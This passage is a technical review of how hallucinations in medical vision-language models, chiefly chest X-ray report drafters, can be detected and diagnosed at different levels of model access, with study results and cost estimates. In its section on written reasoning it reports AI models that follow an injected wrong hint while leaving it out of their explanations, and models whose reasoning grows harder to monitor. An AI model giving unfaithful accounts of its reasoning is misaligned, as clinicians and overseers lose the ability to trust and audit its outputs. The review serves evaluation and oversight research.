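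High token entropy can also mean that the model was choosing between two ways of writing the same thing. Semantic entropy tries to remove that effect. The monitor collects repeated answers, groups them by meaning, and calculates

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{g} p_g \log p_g$$

where *p_g* is the share of answers in group *g*. Five drafts with "no pneumothorax" and five with "no evidence of pneumothorax" form one group, so the semantic entropy is zero. If the second five instead reported a pneumothorax, it would be 0.69. Some versions weight the answers by the model's own probabilities and therefore need gray-box access.

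A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states, so it needs white-box access. The hidden states for a sentence form a vector *h*, often with thousands of numbers. The simplest probe gives each number a weight, adds everything up and converts the sum to a probability:

$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training a probe's weights *w* and constant *b* requires answers labeled right or wrong. The other three methods need no labeled answers, so comparisons between them and a probe are hard to interpret.

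### ReXTrust on chest X-ray reports

In *ReXTrust*, Hardy, Kim and colleagues (2024) built a more elaborate probe for MedVersa, a model that writes chest X-ray reports. They split each report into individual findings and took the hidden state of every token in a finding from a layer about halfway through MedVersa. A small attention network combines these states and estimates the risk that the finding is a hallucination. GPT-4o supplied the labels by comparing each finding with the radiologist's report. Findings that the radiologist's report only partly supported also counted as hallucinations.

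ReXTrust was trained on 1,923 imaging studies from 231 patients and tested on 424 studies from 58 others. Its AUC was 0.875, compared with 0.800 for RadFlag and 0.736 for token entropy. On clinically significant findings, its AUC was 0.896. Adding RadFlag's score raised the overall AUC only to 0.882, so repeated drafts added little to what the probe had already found.

ReXTrust was weak on pneumothorax, the finding that matters most in the running example. Among the findings it scored most confidently, its F1 score was 0.62 for sentences about pneumothorax, compared with 0.91 for those about pneumonia.

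ReXTrust also scores only what the draft contains. *HalluCXR* (2026), a benchmark of errors in chest X-ray interpretation, treats omissions as a separate category from fabrications. ReXTrust can flag a false "no pneumothorax", but it has no tokens to score for a nodule that the draft never mentions. Repeated drafts might help with omissions if a monitor checked whether the findings in the new drafts appear in the original. If seven of ten new drafts mention a nodule and the original doesn't, somebody should look at the X-ray. SelfCheckGPT and RadFlag would miss the nodule because they start from the original draft's sentences.

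### Nine detectors on endoscopy images

*A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest published case for white-box access. Five models that accept images and text answered 12 questions about each of 366 test images of the digestive tract, or 4,392 questions in all. Another model, GREEN, scored each answer against an expert-checked reference, and the researchers counted any answer with less than a perfect score as a hallucination.

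They then tried nine detectors on the same answers. The table gives each detector's AUC, with the share of wrong answers in the first row. (VASE is semantic entropy with extra answers to slightly altered copies of the image.)

| Detector | Access | MedGemma-4B | LLaVA-Med-7B | LLaVA-v1.6-7B | MedGemma-27B | Lingshu-32B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wrong answers* | | *77%* | *57%* | *74%* | *61%* | *44%* | |
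| RadFlag | Black-box | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Black-box | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| AvgProb | Gray-box | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| AvgEnt | Gray-box | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| MaxProb | Gray-box | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| MaxEnt | Gray-box | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | Gray-box | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
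| VASE | Gray-box | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| ReXTrust | White-box | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

ReXTrust, which the team retrained for each model, beat the best rival every time, by 0.095 to 0.335 in AUC and by 0.195 on average. Its mean AUC was 0.89, compared with 0.66 for maximum token entropy, the best gray-box score.

Gray-box access still helped on the two largest models, where the token scores reached 0.70 to 0.81. Methods that needed ten extra answers per question mostly did worse than those that used the probabilities from a single answer. RadFlag fell from 0.80 on X-ray reports to 0.46 here, slightly worse than guessing. Very short answers may partly explain this. Lingshu-32B's averaged about three words, which leaves little room for repeated answers to differ.

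### When a model is consistently wrong

Detectors based on repeated answers or token probabilities work only if the model is uncertain when it is wrong. They will rate as safe any confident confabulation, meaning a hallucination that the model repeats consistently or assigns high probability.

In the example that Lawal and colleagues give, Lingshu-32B was looking at the cecum, the pouch where the large intestine begins. It answered "Colon" in eight of ten repeats and "Cecum" in the other two. SelfCheckGPT gave the wrong answer a score of 0.105, on a scale where 0 means that no repeat contradicts it. Semantic entropy, calculated from the shares, would be 0.50, compared with 2.30 if all ten answers had different meanings. (GREEN's label is strict here, since many clinicians would call the cecum part of the colon.)

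The researchers counted a wrong answer as a confident confabulation if at least 80% of the repeats agreed. These made up 8.9% of all wrong answers and 20.4% of Lingshu-32B's. This is a real blind spot, but it is too small to explain the near-chance results. A detector that ranked every confident confabulation below all the correct answers, and every other error above all the correct answers, would still have an overall AUC of about 0.91. Most of the failure must have another cause, perhaps that the models also varied their correct answers.

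A probe could detect the cecum error if the hidden states that produce it differ from those that produce correct answers. But the probe could also just learn that "colon" is usually a wrong answer in this dataset, whose normal landmarks are the cecum, the pylorus and the Z-line. A detector trained on the text could learn that too.

### Access or training?

Lawal and colleagues trained ReXTrust on up to 2,400 answers per model, drawn from the same dataset as the test questions. GREEN labeled both the training and test answers. The eight rivals had no training on this dataset, so the 19.5-point gap combines the value of hidden states with the value of labeled examples, in unknown proportions. With 12 structured questions per image, a probe could also have learned which kinds of question each model tends to get wrong, or which answers GREEN tends to mark down.

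The high error rates also helped, because with 44% to 77% of answers wrong, 2,400 answers contain roughly 1,100 to 1,800 errors to learn from. At a 2% error rate, 2,400 X-ray drafts would contain about 48. Finding 1,100 would mean labeling 55,000 drafts, more than five months of the hospital group's output. A language model could label the drafts by comparing them with signed reports, but it would miss any errors the radiologist overlooked.

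A fairer test gives every detector the same training. Thomas, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports*, did this with chest X-ray reports written by a model called MAIRA-2. They labeled each sentence by checking automatically whether the radiologist's report supported it, and trained three kinds of detector on the same sentences:

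- the ReXTrust design, which used MAIRA-2's hidden states
- a gray-box classifier, which used 13 statistics such as sentence length and token entropy
- a small language model, which used the reason for the exam, other clinical context and the report so far, but had neither the X-ray nor any internal signal

The text-only detector reached an AUC of 0.834 or 0.841, depending on its size, compared with 0.819 for ReXTrust and 0.701 for the gray-box classifier, which uses token probabilities. The margins of error for the text-only detector and ReXTrust overlap, so it is sensible to treat them as tied. The labels were also noisy, since the model that made them is right about 80% of the time on its own test set. Still, training removed ReXTrust's lead over text but not its lead over token probabilities.

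A text-only detector has no access to the X-ray, so it cannot determine whether a particular patient has a pneumothorax. It can learn which statements tend to be wrong. For example, MAIRA-2 may often invent a comparison with an earlier scan, or rarely be wrong when it writes that the bones are normal. If two patients have the same clinical context and identical drafts, and only one has a pneumothorax, the detector will give both drafts the same score.

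Text-only scores are of limited use for monitoring. If the hospital buys portable X-ray machines and the tool starts missing pneumothoraces on their images, the wording of the drafts may hardly change, and so the scores may hardly change either. Hidden states depend partly on the image, so a probe that reads them could in principle detect the change. ReXTrust's AUC does not show whether it makes much use of the image.

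### Detectors that ignore the picture

*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different detectors flagged objects that six models invented when captioning 5,000 ordinary photographs. Models tend to invent objects late in a caption, after they have described the obvious ones, so the researchers included a detector that used only a word's position in the caption.

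Position alone had an average AUC of 79.7 out of 100. The best of five internal methods scored 81.3, and token entropy scored 71.9. The best method adds up how strongly the model draws on the image as it produces each word, which sounds like a good test of whether the word comes from the image.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the internal methods depended on a word's position. They deleted the sentences before a word, which moved it toward the start, and recalculated its score. In a separate run, they replaced those sentences with uninformative text, which removed their content but kept the word in about the same place. On one model, position accounted for about 93% and 98% of the drop in score for the two attention-based methods. Both methods did nearly as well as before when the researchers replaced the photograph with a blank gray image, which should have defeated any detector that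 relied on the picture. Both fell to near chance when the prompt asked for the smallest objects first.

The researchers also separated hallucinations that persisted with a blank image, which probably came from language patterns, from those that depended on the image. The internal methods were clearly better than token probabilities only on the first group. This result is more worrying for X-rays, because a drafting tool that misreads a faint line at the edge of the lung is making the second kind of error.

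This doesn't prove that ReXTrust has the same fault, because the five internal methods are fixed formulas rather than trained probes, and X-ray reports have their own customary order. But a manufacturer with white-box access can easily test its probe by comparing it with a detector that uses only position, and by rerunning it with a blank image in place of the X-ray. It shouldn't rely on the probe until it has done both.

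Test sets can also contain shortcuts. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, a popular benchmark, every probe in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) had an AUC of at least 0.997. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) got 0.98 on HaluEval by comparing the wording of the right and wrong answers, without using a model's internals. A near-perfect score on HaluEval is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects hallucinations. The same concern applies to *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (Wilson and Akrout, 2026), which trained a text-only detector and tested it partly on HaluEval's summaries.

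Hussain and Kantarcioglu got opposite results on two benchmarks without this flaw. On one, two trained probes averaged about 0.88, while every method without labels did little better than chance. On the other, RAGTruth, which tests whether answers stick to documents supplied with the question, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. This result counts against using these methods to monitor tools that summarize charts or retrieve old reports, although the RAGTruth test set had only about 100 answers.

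### Comparisons across many tasks

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison by access level. It covers 16 detectors and 17 datasets, none made up of clinical records or images. Averaged over all tasks, access level made little difference to mean AUC. On one Llama model, the mean was 0.661 for black-box methods, 0.665 for gray-box and 0.659 for white-box. On one Qwen model, the figures were 0.606, 0.646 and 0.650.

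These averages slightly understate what white-box access can do, because they include several weak methods that nobody would choose. For question answering on a larger Llama model, the best trained probe scored 0.82, compared with 0.76 for the best gray-box method and 0.74 for the best black-box method. The probe's six-point lead over gray-box access is much smaller than the 19.5-point lead in the endoscopy benchmark, and again only the probe was trained. On summaries, the ranking varied by model. With the smaller Llama model, a version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.70, while the best white-box method scored 0.62.

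One of the trained probes that failed on RAGTruth in *PARALLAX* scored between 0.70 and 0.78 on the same dataset in *OpenHalDet*. The studies used the dataset differently. Li and colleagues had their own models write new answers, which GPT-4o-mini labeled, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu used answers that human experts had annotated. Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue in *Mycelium* that a detector's score depends on the benchmark as well as the detector, and that scores from two benchmarks are comparable only if both define errors compatibly and at the same level of detail. A buyer therefore learns little from the AUC in a vendor's brochure without knowing what counted as an error and who decided.

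Different kinds of evidence may work best in combination. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors that use the model's own behavior (its probabilities, hidden states and repeated answers) with verifiers that look up evidence in Wikipedia. On one model, the detectors based on model behavior did better on four of six datasets, and on another, each kind did better on three. When a detector of one kind was wrong, a detector of the other kind was right about 63% of the time, compared with about 50% for another detector of the same kind. Simple combinations of the two kinds often beat either alone. For X-ray drafts, this suggests pairing an internal signal with an independent check of the image, such as the yes-or-no networks that Fang and colleagues used for brain scans, before adding a second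 internal signal.

### New hospitals and new models

Both ReXTrust studies of X-ray reports trained and tested their probes on MIMIC-CXR, whose images come from a single Boston hospital, so neither shows how well a probe would work at another hospital, with other scanners and patients. The closest evidence comes from text, where probes often fail when the subject changes.

Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, trained a standard probe on biomedical questions and got AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 on four models. When they trained it on general questions and tested it on the biomedical ones, the AUCs fell to 0.55 to 0.64. A black-box method that needed no training and only compared ten repeated answers scored 0.73 to 0.81 on the same biomedical questions. A hospital without labeled examples of its own would have done better with that method than with a probe trained on general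 questions.

Their redesigned probe recovered most of the loss. If *h_Q* and *h_A* are the hidden states at the end of the question and the answer, the new probe uses only the part of *h_A* that doesn't point in the direction of *h_Q*:

$$v = h_A - \frac{h_A \cdot h_Q}{\lVert h_Q \rVert^2}\, h_Q$$

The idea is that the removed part mostly reflects the topic. This probe, trained on general questions, scored 0.72 to 0.78 on biomedical ones. It might also help with a change of hospital, but Yao and colleagues tested a change of subject in text, not a change of scanner.

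*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) found a similar problem with medical exam questions. Simple probes trained on 8,000 such questions had AUCs of 0.51, 0.70 and 0.74 on a small, a medium and a large model. In a separate test on another model, a probe trained on trivia and math had an AUC of 0.51 on the exam questions, no better than guessing.

Changing the model can hurt a detector's performance more than changing the subject. Thomas and colleagues trained detectors on MAIRA-2's reports, then applied them to reports by a different model, CheXagent. The text-only detectors fell to 0.73 and 0.75, while ReXTrust fell to 0.41 and classified every sentence as correct. A probe's weights fit one model's hidden states, and the same position in another model's vector can mean something unrelated. After switching models, the manufacturer would have to retrain the probe, which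 requires new labeled drafts and continued access to hidden states. A minor update to the same model might reduce performance less, but that would need testing.

A probe can also use hidden states from a model that didn't write the answer. Mrykhin and Malykh ran probes on the hidden states of models processing other models' answers to trivia questions. Each probe generally did best on answers written by the model it was run on. But for any given set of answers, the best probe was usually the one on the largest model, whether or not that model had written them. *Grounding Probes* (2026) also runs its probes on a separate model, an open-weight "observer" that processes the finished answer.

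This weakens the argument that a monitor needs access to the drafting model's hidden states. If a larger outside model detects errors as well or better, much of the signal must be available from the question and answer, not only from those hidden states. A hospital could run such an observer on its own servers with only log access, and the observer would still work, at least roughly, after the developer changed the drafting model. However, the experiments used short text answers, and an observer for X-ray drafts would also have to interpret the image well.

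### How many drafts clinicians would have to check

A difference in AUC matters to a hospital mainly through the number of drafts its clinicians have to check. Suppose 200 of the month's 10,000 drafts (2%) contain an error, and the hospital group wants a detector to flag 160 of them (80%). Assume also that the scores of sound and wrong drafts follow two bell curves of equal width, with centers *d* standard deviations apart. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

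$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{share of sound drafts flagged} = 1 - \Phi(d - 0.84)$$

With an AUC of 0.89 (*d* = 1.73), the detector flags about 19% of the 9,800 sound drafts. Including the 160 errors, clinicians would have about 2,000 drafts to check, which would take 100 hours a month at three minutes each. With an AUC of 0.66 (*d* = 0.58), the detector flags about 60% of the sound drafts, which raises the total to about 6,000 drafts and 300 hours a month.

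The table applies the same calculation to the three medical studies. Only rows from the same study are comparable.

| Study | Detector | Access | Trained on labeled examples | AUC | Drafts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy (Lawal and colleagues) | MaxEnt | Gray-box | No | 0.66 | 6,000 |
| | ReXTrust | White-box | Yes | 0.89 | 2,000 |
| X-ray reports (Hardy and colleagues) | Token entropy | Gray-box | No | 0.74 | 4,900 |
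| | RadFlag | Black-box | No | 0.80 | 3,700 |
| | ReXTrust | White-box | Yes | 0.88 | 2,300 |
| X-ray reports (Thomas and colleagues) | Token statistics | Gray-box | Yes | 0.70 | 5,400 |
| | ReXTrust | White-box | Yes | 0.82 | 3,400 |
| | Text-only, larger version | Black-box | Yes | 0.84 | 2,900 |

Even in the best row, about 12 sound drafts are flagged for every wrong one. The true ratio would probably be worse, because the studies measured AUC on single findings, sentences or short answers, and a draft with 20 findings has 20 chances of a false alarm. If false alarms are independent, the detector could flag only about 1% of sound findings to keep false flags to about 19% of sound drafts. At an AUC of 0.89 per finding, it would then catch only about 28% of wrong findings instead of 80%. But each flag would point to one sentence, which takes less time to check than a whole draft.

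A much weaker detector can show whether errors are becoming more common. Under the original assumptions, clinicians who read only the 400 highest-scoring drafts would find about 90 errors with the 0.89 detector and about 24 with the 0.66 detector, compared with eight in a random 400. If they kept the same cutoff and the error rate doubled, both counts would roughly double, and either increase would be easy to notice. White-box access would therefore help most with catching individual bad drafts. Token probabilities or a trained text-only detector might well be enough to track a monthly trend.

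Either use depends on the detector still performing as well as it did when last tested. If the developer replaced the drafting model and ReXTrust reacted as it did to CheXagent's reports, flags would drop to zero, which would look like an improvement on a monthly chart. A manufacturer that relies on a probe should retest it on labeled drafts whenever its daily checks suggest that the model has changed.

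## Can internal access explain why a failure happened?

A detector can flag a bad draft without showing why it is bad, but device rules also require manufacturers to look for the reason. ISO 13485 requires a manufacturer to determine the causes of nonconformities and act to stop them from recurring. The EU's MDR requires manufacturers to investigate serious incidents.

Monitors can identify most causes outside the model from logs and repeated runs on the original model version. For faults the model learned in training, hidden states have so far been more useful for generating explanations than for proving them.

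### Five possible causes of a missed pneumothorax

Suppose the drafting tool writes "no pneumothorax" for a patient in intensive care. The radiologist signs the report, and a CT scan the next day shows a collapsed lung. At least five things could have gone wrong.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would settle it | Access that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor image | Radiologists can't see the pneumothorax in the copy the model received, or a sharper copy corrects the draft | Log (including the processed image) and black-box |
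| Faulty prompt | Changing only the instructions or the reason for the exam corrects the draft | Log (including the full prompt) and black-box |
| Wrong retrieved report | The report belongs to another patient, and removing it corrects the draft | Log and black-box |
| Changed model | The old version finds the pneumothorax and the new one misses it, with identical inputs | Log (including the version) and black-box access to both versions |
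| Shortcut learned in training | The tool misses pneumothoraces mainly when some irrelevant cue is absent, and adding or removing the cue changes the draft | Black-box and labeled X-rays; documentation to trace the origin; white-box to suggest the cue |

The hospital can compare the CT scan with the X-ray in its archive, but the model may have received a smaller copy of the X-ray. If a radiologist can see the thin line of the collapsed lung in the original but not in the copy, the manufacturer's resizing is the likely cause of the failure. The tool should arguably also have warned that the image was poor. *CheXthought* (2026) tested for this ability by blurring or shrinking 300 chest X-rays and checking whether models recognized that the image quality limited their reading.

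### Replaying the draft

A replay sends the logged inputs back to the model version that wrote the draft. One replay proves little if the software picks tokens at random, so the investigator runs many. Suppose 18 of 20 replays also miss the pneumothorax. The investigator then removes the retrieved report, changes nothing else, and runs the model another 20 times. If only three of the new drafts miss the pneumothorax, the retrieved report is almost certainly part of the cause, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about twice in a million attempts.

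If no replay reproduces the miss, it may be an error the model makes only occasionally. An error that occurs in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 replays, and the investigator would need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Alternatively, the log may be incomplete, or the developer may have changed a filter that the version label doesn't cover.

Sometimes either of two changes will correct the draft, such as removing the wrong report or using a sharper image. The wrong report and the poor image then both contributed to the error, and the manufacturer has to decide which is more practical to fix.

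An investigator can also keep the text and replace the X-ray with one that shows an obvious pneumothorax. If the draft still says "no pneumothorax", the model is probably following the text or ignoring the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) used swaps like this to test eight open-weight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes whatever image it received. Three other models did use the image, but they changed only 48% to 54% of their correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite diagnosis, and about a quarter when it had the same diagnosis. One swap therefore proves little about a particular draft, and an investigator would need to try many X-rays.

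These tests need a complete log and the model version that made the mistake, but not token probabilities or hidden states. The developer may have retired that version by the time a CT scan or a lawsuit reveals the mistake.

### When the fault is in the model

A replay can show that the model misses a pneumothorax even with a clear image, a sound prompt and no retrieved report, but it can't show why. Kale and Bajwa (2026) investigated this kind of failure in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*. They asked five open models whether chest X-rays showed various findings. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL found none of 432 pneumothoraces. On the same images, MedGemma found 38% and Lingshu 67%.

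Kale and Bajwa first tried to explain the failure from inputs and outputs. Qwen found no pneumothorax with any of four prompts, and HuatuoGPT stayed close to chance. Neither found any in images where pneumothorax was the only labeled finding. Full resolution didn't help Qwen on a sample of 100 positive images, and a version of Qwen about ten times larger found only 19 of the 432 pneumothoraces. In a second set of 432, where radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax, both models missed them all, even the 144 largest. These black-box tests ruled out the prompt, the resolution and bad labels as sufficient explanations.

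The researchers then measured how much probability each model gave to "yes" and "no" as its first word, which requires gray-box access. They also trained a probe to predict pneumothorax from the last layer's hidden states. The AUCs below show how well each measure separated X-rays with a pneumothorax from those without.

| Model | Pneumothoraces found | AUC, token probabilities | AUC, probe | AUC, probe on the outlined set |
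|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 38% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0% | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.72 |

Both failing models gave "yes" a somewhat higher probability when there was a pneumothorax, but never enough to change the answer. Kale and Bajwa conclude that the models represent the finding internally and suppress it at the output. If so, a manufacturer might fix the problem by adjusting how the model turns its probabilities into an answer, without improving its vision. Kale and Bajwa haven't tested such a fix.

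"Suppress" is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. A probe shows that hidden states contain information about a pneumothorax, but not that the model uses it, as the researchers acknowledge. Testing for suppression would require changing the hidden states in the direction the probe found and checking whether the answer changed. The signal was also weaker in the failing models than in the working ones, so poor vision is probably part of the problem. Token probabilities did about as well as the probe on the first set of images, so much of this diagnosis needed only gray-box access.

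Kale and Bajwa found where the signal weakened inside the failing models, but the cause is still unknown. The training records may hold the most informative clue. Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision are both medical versions of Qwen2.5-VL, but only Lingshu's further training fixed the failure. Someone with both sets of training data could look for the difference. Casper and colleagues list tracing a fault to a dataset or a developer's decision among the main benefits of documentation access.

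### The chest drain shortcut

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, so many X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" show a drain. A model trained on them can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. It will then do worst on patients who haven't been treated yet, for whom a missed diagnosis is most harmful.

A monitor can test for this without internal access by comparing results on pneumothoraces with and without a drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites an earlier study in which six models trained on paired images and text did better on X-rays with drains. Training a detector to sort the X-rays also takes little compute. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), an AI coding agent designed a drain detector that trained in 30 minutes on one graphics card. The detector found every drain in its test set and classified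 97.1% of the images correctly. With about 60 pneumothoraces of each kind, a monitor would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 30% miss rate without drains and a 10% miss rate with them.

Such a gap would be evidence of a shortcut, but not proof, because patients with drains differ in other ways, such as having more of their X-rays taken on portable machines. The investigator could rerun the tool on two versions of each image, one with the drain covered and one with an area of the same size covered elsewhere. If many more drafts miss the pneumothorax when the drain is covered, the tool is relying on the drain to detect it.

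A probe can also detect a drain instead of the pneumothorax itself. When Kale and Bajwa kept only the 92 positive X-rays without a visible drain, the AUC of Lingshu's probe fell from 0.79 to 0.60, and the AUCs for the two failing models fell below 0.5. They answer this objection with the set of outlined pneumothoraces, but the outlines only confirm that the patients have a pneumothorax, and the same images may also show drains. That set also isn't fully independent, because its images come from the same public collection as the first.

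Internal access is more clearly useful when nobody knows which cue to suspect. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), AI agents scored a model's internal features from 0 to 10 for whether they responded to tubes or to other spurious cues. Besides features for drains, they found features for heart-monitor leads, text such as "portable" printed on the image, and the black border around it. A manufacturer could then check each of these cues by editing images.

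### Does written reasoning reveal the cause?

The cause of a failure appears much easier to find when a model writes out its reasoning. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a reader study in which an X-ray model's full reasoning helped radiologists audit errors, saved them time and increased their confidence. The added confidence is only a benefit if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects what actually produced the answer.

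In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rely on the reasoning they give for their answers. They used 100 medical exam questions and three closed models that developers have since replaced: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. Each model listed its reasoning steps and quoted the part of the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer, which they interpret as a sign that the models often justified their answers after the fact.

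That result is weaker than it sounds, because an exam question usually contains several clues to the same diagnosis. A model that used all of them could lose one and still give the same answer. Deletions also corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, but each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers to correct, and average accuracy fell slightly after the deletions.

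Their other experiment is more convincing because they knew the cause. They added a hint that named a wrong option, and the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases. In the X-ray example, another patient's report that reads "no pneumothorax" could act as such a hint. The tool might then write that the lung markings reach the chest wall, without mentioning the report. An investigator with the log could still find the report.

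In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) got a more favorable result by editing the reasoning itself. They changed one clinical detail in a model's own text, such as the side or severity of a finding, and checked whether the answer changed to match. When they presented the edited text as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med's answer followed it in 33.3% of cases and MedGemma's in 55.9%. When they inserted it as if the model had just written it, these rates rose to 73.5% and 61.6%. The second method is the stronger test, but it requires control over the text the model continues from, which they had because both models are open-weight.

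The two studies are compatible because a model's answer can depend on its written reasoning even if that reasoning omits what prompted it. For example, a misfiled report could lead the model to write "the lungs are fully expanded", and that sentence could then lead to "no pneumothorax". Editing the sentence would change the answer, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the report was involved. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in current evaluations and recommends measuring it with interventions like these rather than by scoring the text.

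An API that returns only a summary of the reasoning makes this harder. If the summary doesn't mention the previous report, the manufacturer can't tell whether the full reasoning did. It also can't edit one sentence of the original reasoning and let the model continue from there. It can still run replays, because it has the final draft and the logged inputs. Without the full reasoning, the manufacturer has one less place to look for possible causes, though it is unclear how often the missing text would have contained the right one.

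Even full reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team is increasingly concerned that models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. These are general-purpose models, but a manufacturer that upgrades the foundation model in its device could see the same change.

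### Features inside a radiology model

A probe can only look for something its designer already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding concepts inside a model without choosing them beforehand. It converts each hidden state *h* into a much longer list of numbers *f*, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the hidden state from that list:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

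Here *σ* sets all but the strongest entries to zero, and training makes the rebuilt state *ĥ* as close as possible to *h*. Each entry in *f* is called a feature. Because only a few are active at once, researchers hope that each stands for one concept, such as a chest tube. They can then test a feature by steering, which means adding a multiple *α* of its direction *dᵢ* (column *i* of *W*_dec) to the hidden state and seeing how the output changes:

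$$h' = h + \alpha\, d_i$$

Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, applied this method to the report-writing model MAIRA-2. They extracted 16,384 features from the hidden states of a middle layer. GPT-4o described each feature from examples that activated it. A language model then used the description to predict which new examples would activate the feature, and the researchers scored the predictions from 0 to 1.

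Only 288 descriptions (1.8%) scored above 0.75, while 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, the level treated as random. The best ones are relevant to the running example, including one for the placement or removal of chest tubes that scored 0.96. An investigator could check whether the feature it describes was active when MAIRA-2 reported or missed a pneumothorax. But GPT-4o was given only text, so the description shows that the feature is associated with reports about tubes, not that MAIRA-2 detected a tube in the image.

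Steering sometimes changed only the intended part of a report, but in other cases it also changed other parts or had no visible effect. If increasing the tube feature made MAIRA-2 report a pneumothorax and changed nothing else, that would be good evidence of the shortcut, but the result would be hard to interpret if half the report changed as well.

### Finding and reducing the influence of race

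The most complete test of this method in clinical text is *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025), which studied two of Google's Gemma 2 models using hospital discharge summaries of Black and white patients. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, but the single feature most associated with Black patients still predicted a patient's recorded race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

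The features first had to be relabeled because their existing descriptions were based on general text. One feature labeled as vehicle maintenance responded to heart valve replacements. The race feature responded to "African American", as expected, but also to cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds. Few people testing the model from outside would have thought to check all of these associations.

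Ahsan and Wallace then increased the feature while the models judged whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of patients judged at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Increasing a feature for white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the written explanations mentioned race as a factor.

These effects are probably larger than those in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the steering strength partly for how often it produced a "yes". The feature also responds to violence, so increasing it may have added the idea of violence directly, without the model relying on race. In that case, an explanation that left out race could still be faithful. The experiment does show that the feature affects the output, which the AUC alone could not.

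Switching the feature off reduced stereotyping in a simple task but had little effect in more realistic ones. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and switching the feature off lowered it to 46%. In more realistic tasks, such as assessing a patient's risk from a hospital note, the researchers switched off seven race-related features in the smaller model and nine in the larger. The gap between Black and white patients did not change in three of five tasks and narrowed slightly in the other two. A one-line instruction to ignore race reduced the gap in four of the five, although it overcorrected in one.

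The researchers found that gap by changing the patient's stated race in an otherwise identical note and comparing the model's scores for "yes" and "no". A manufacturer with gray-box access could do the same, and one with black-box access could count changed answers. White-box access helped reveal what the models associated with race, but it did little to correct the problem in the realistic tasks. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be too entangled with clinical concepts in those tasks for a few features to capture it.

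### How much developers can explain

Developers have full access to their own models, but their researchers still can't fully explain how those models work. According to Lindsey, this has proven difficult, and Anthropic's team now concentrates on safety work that could pay off within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

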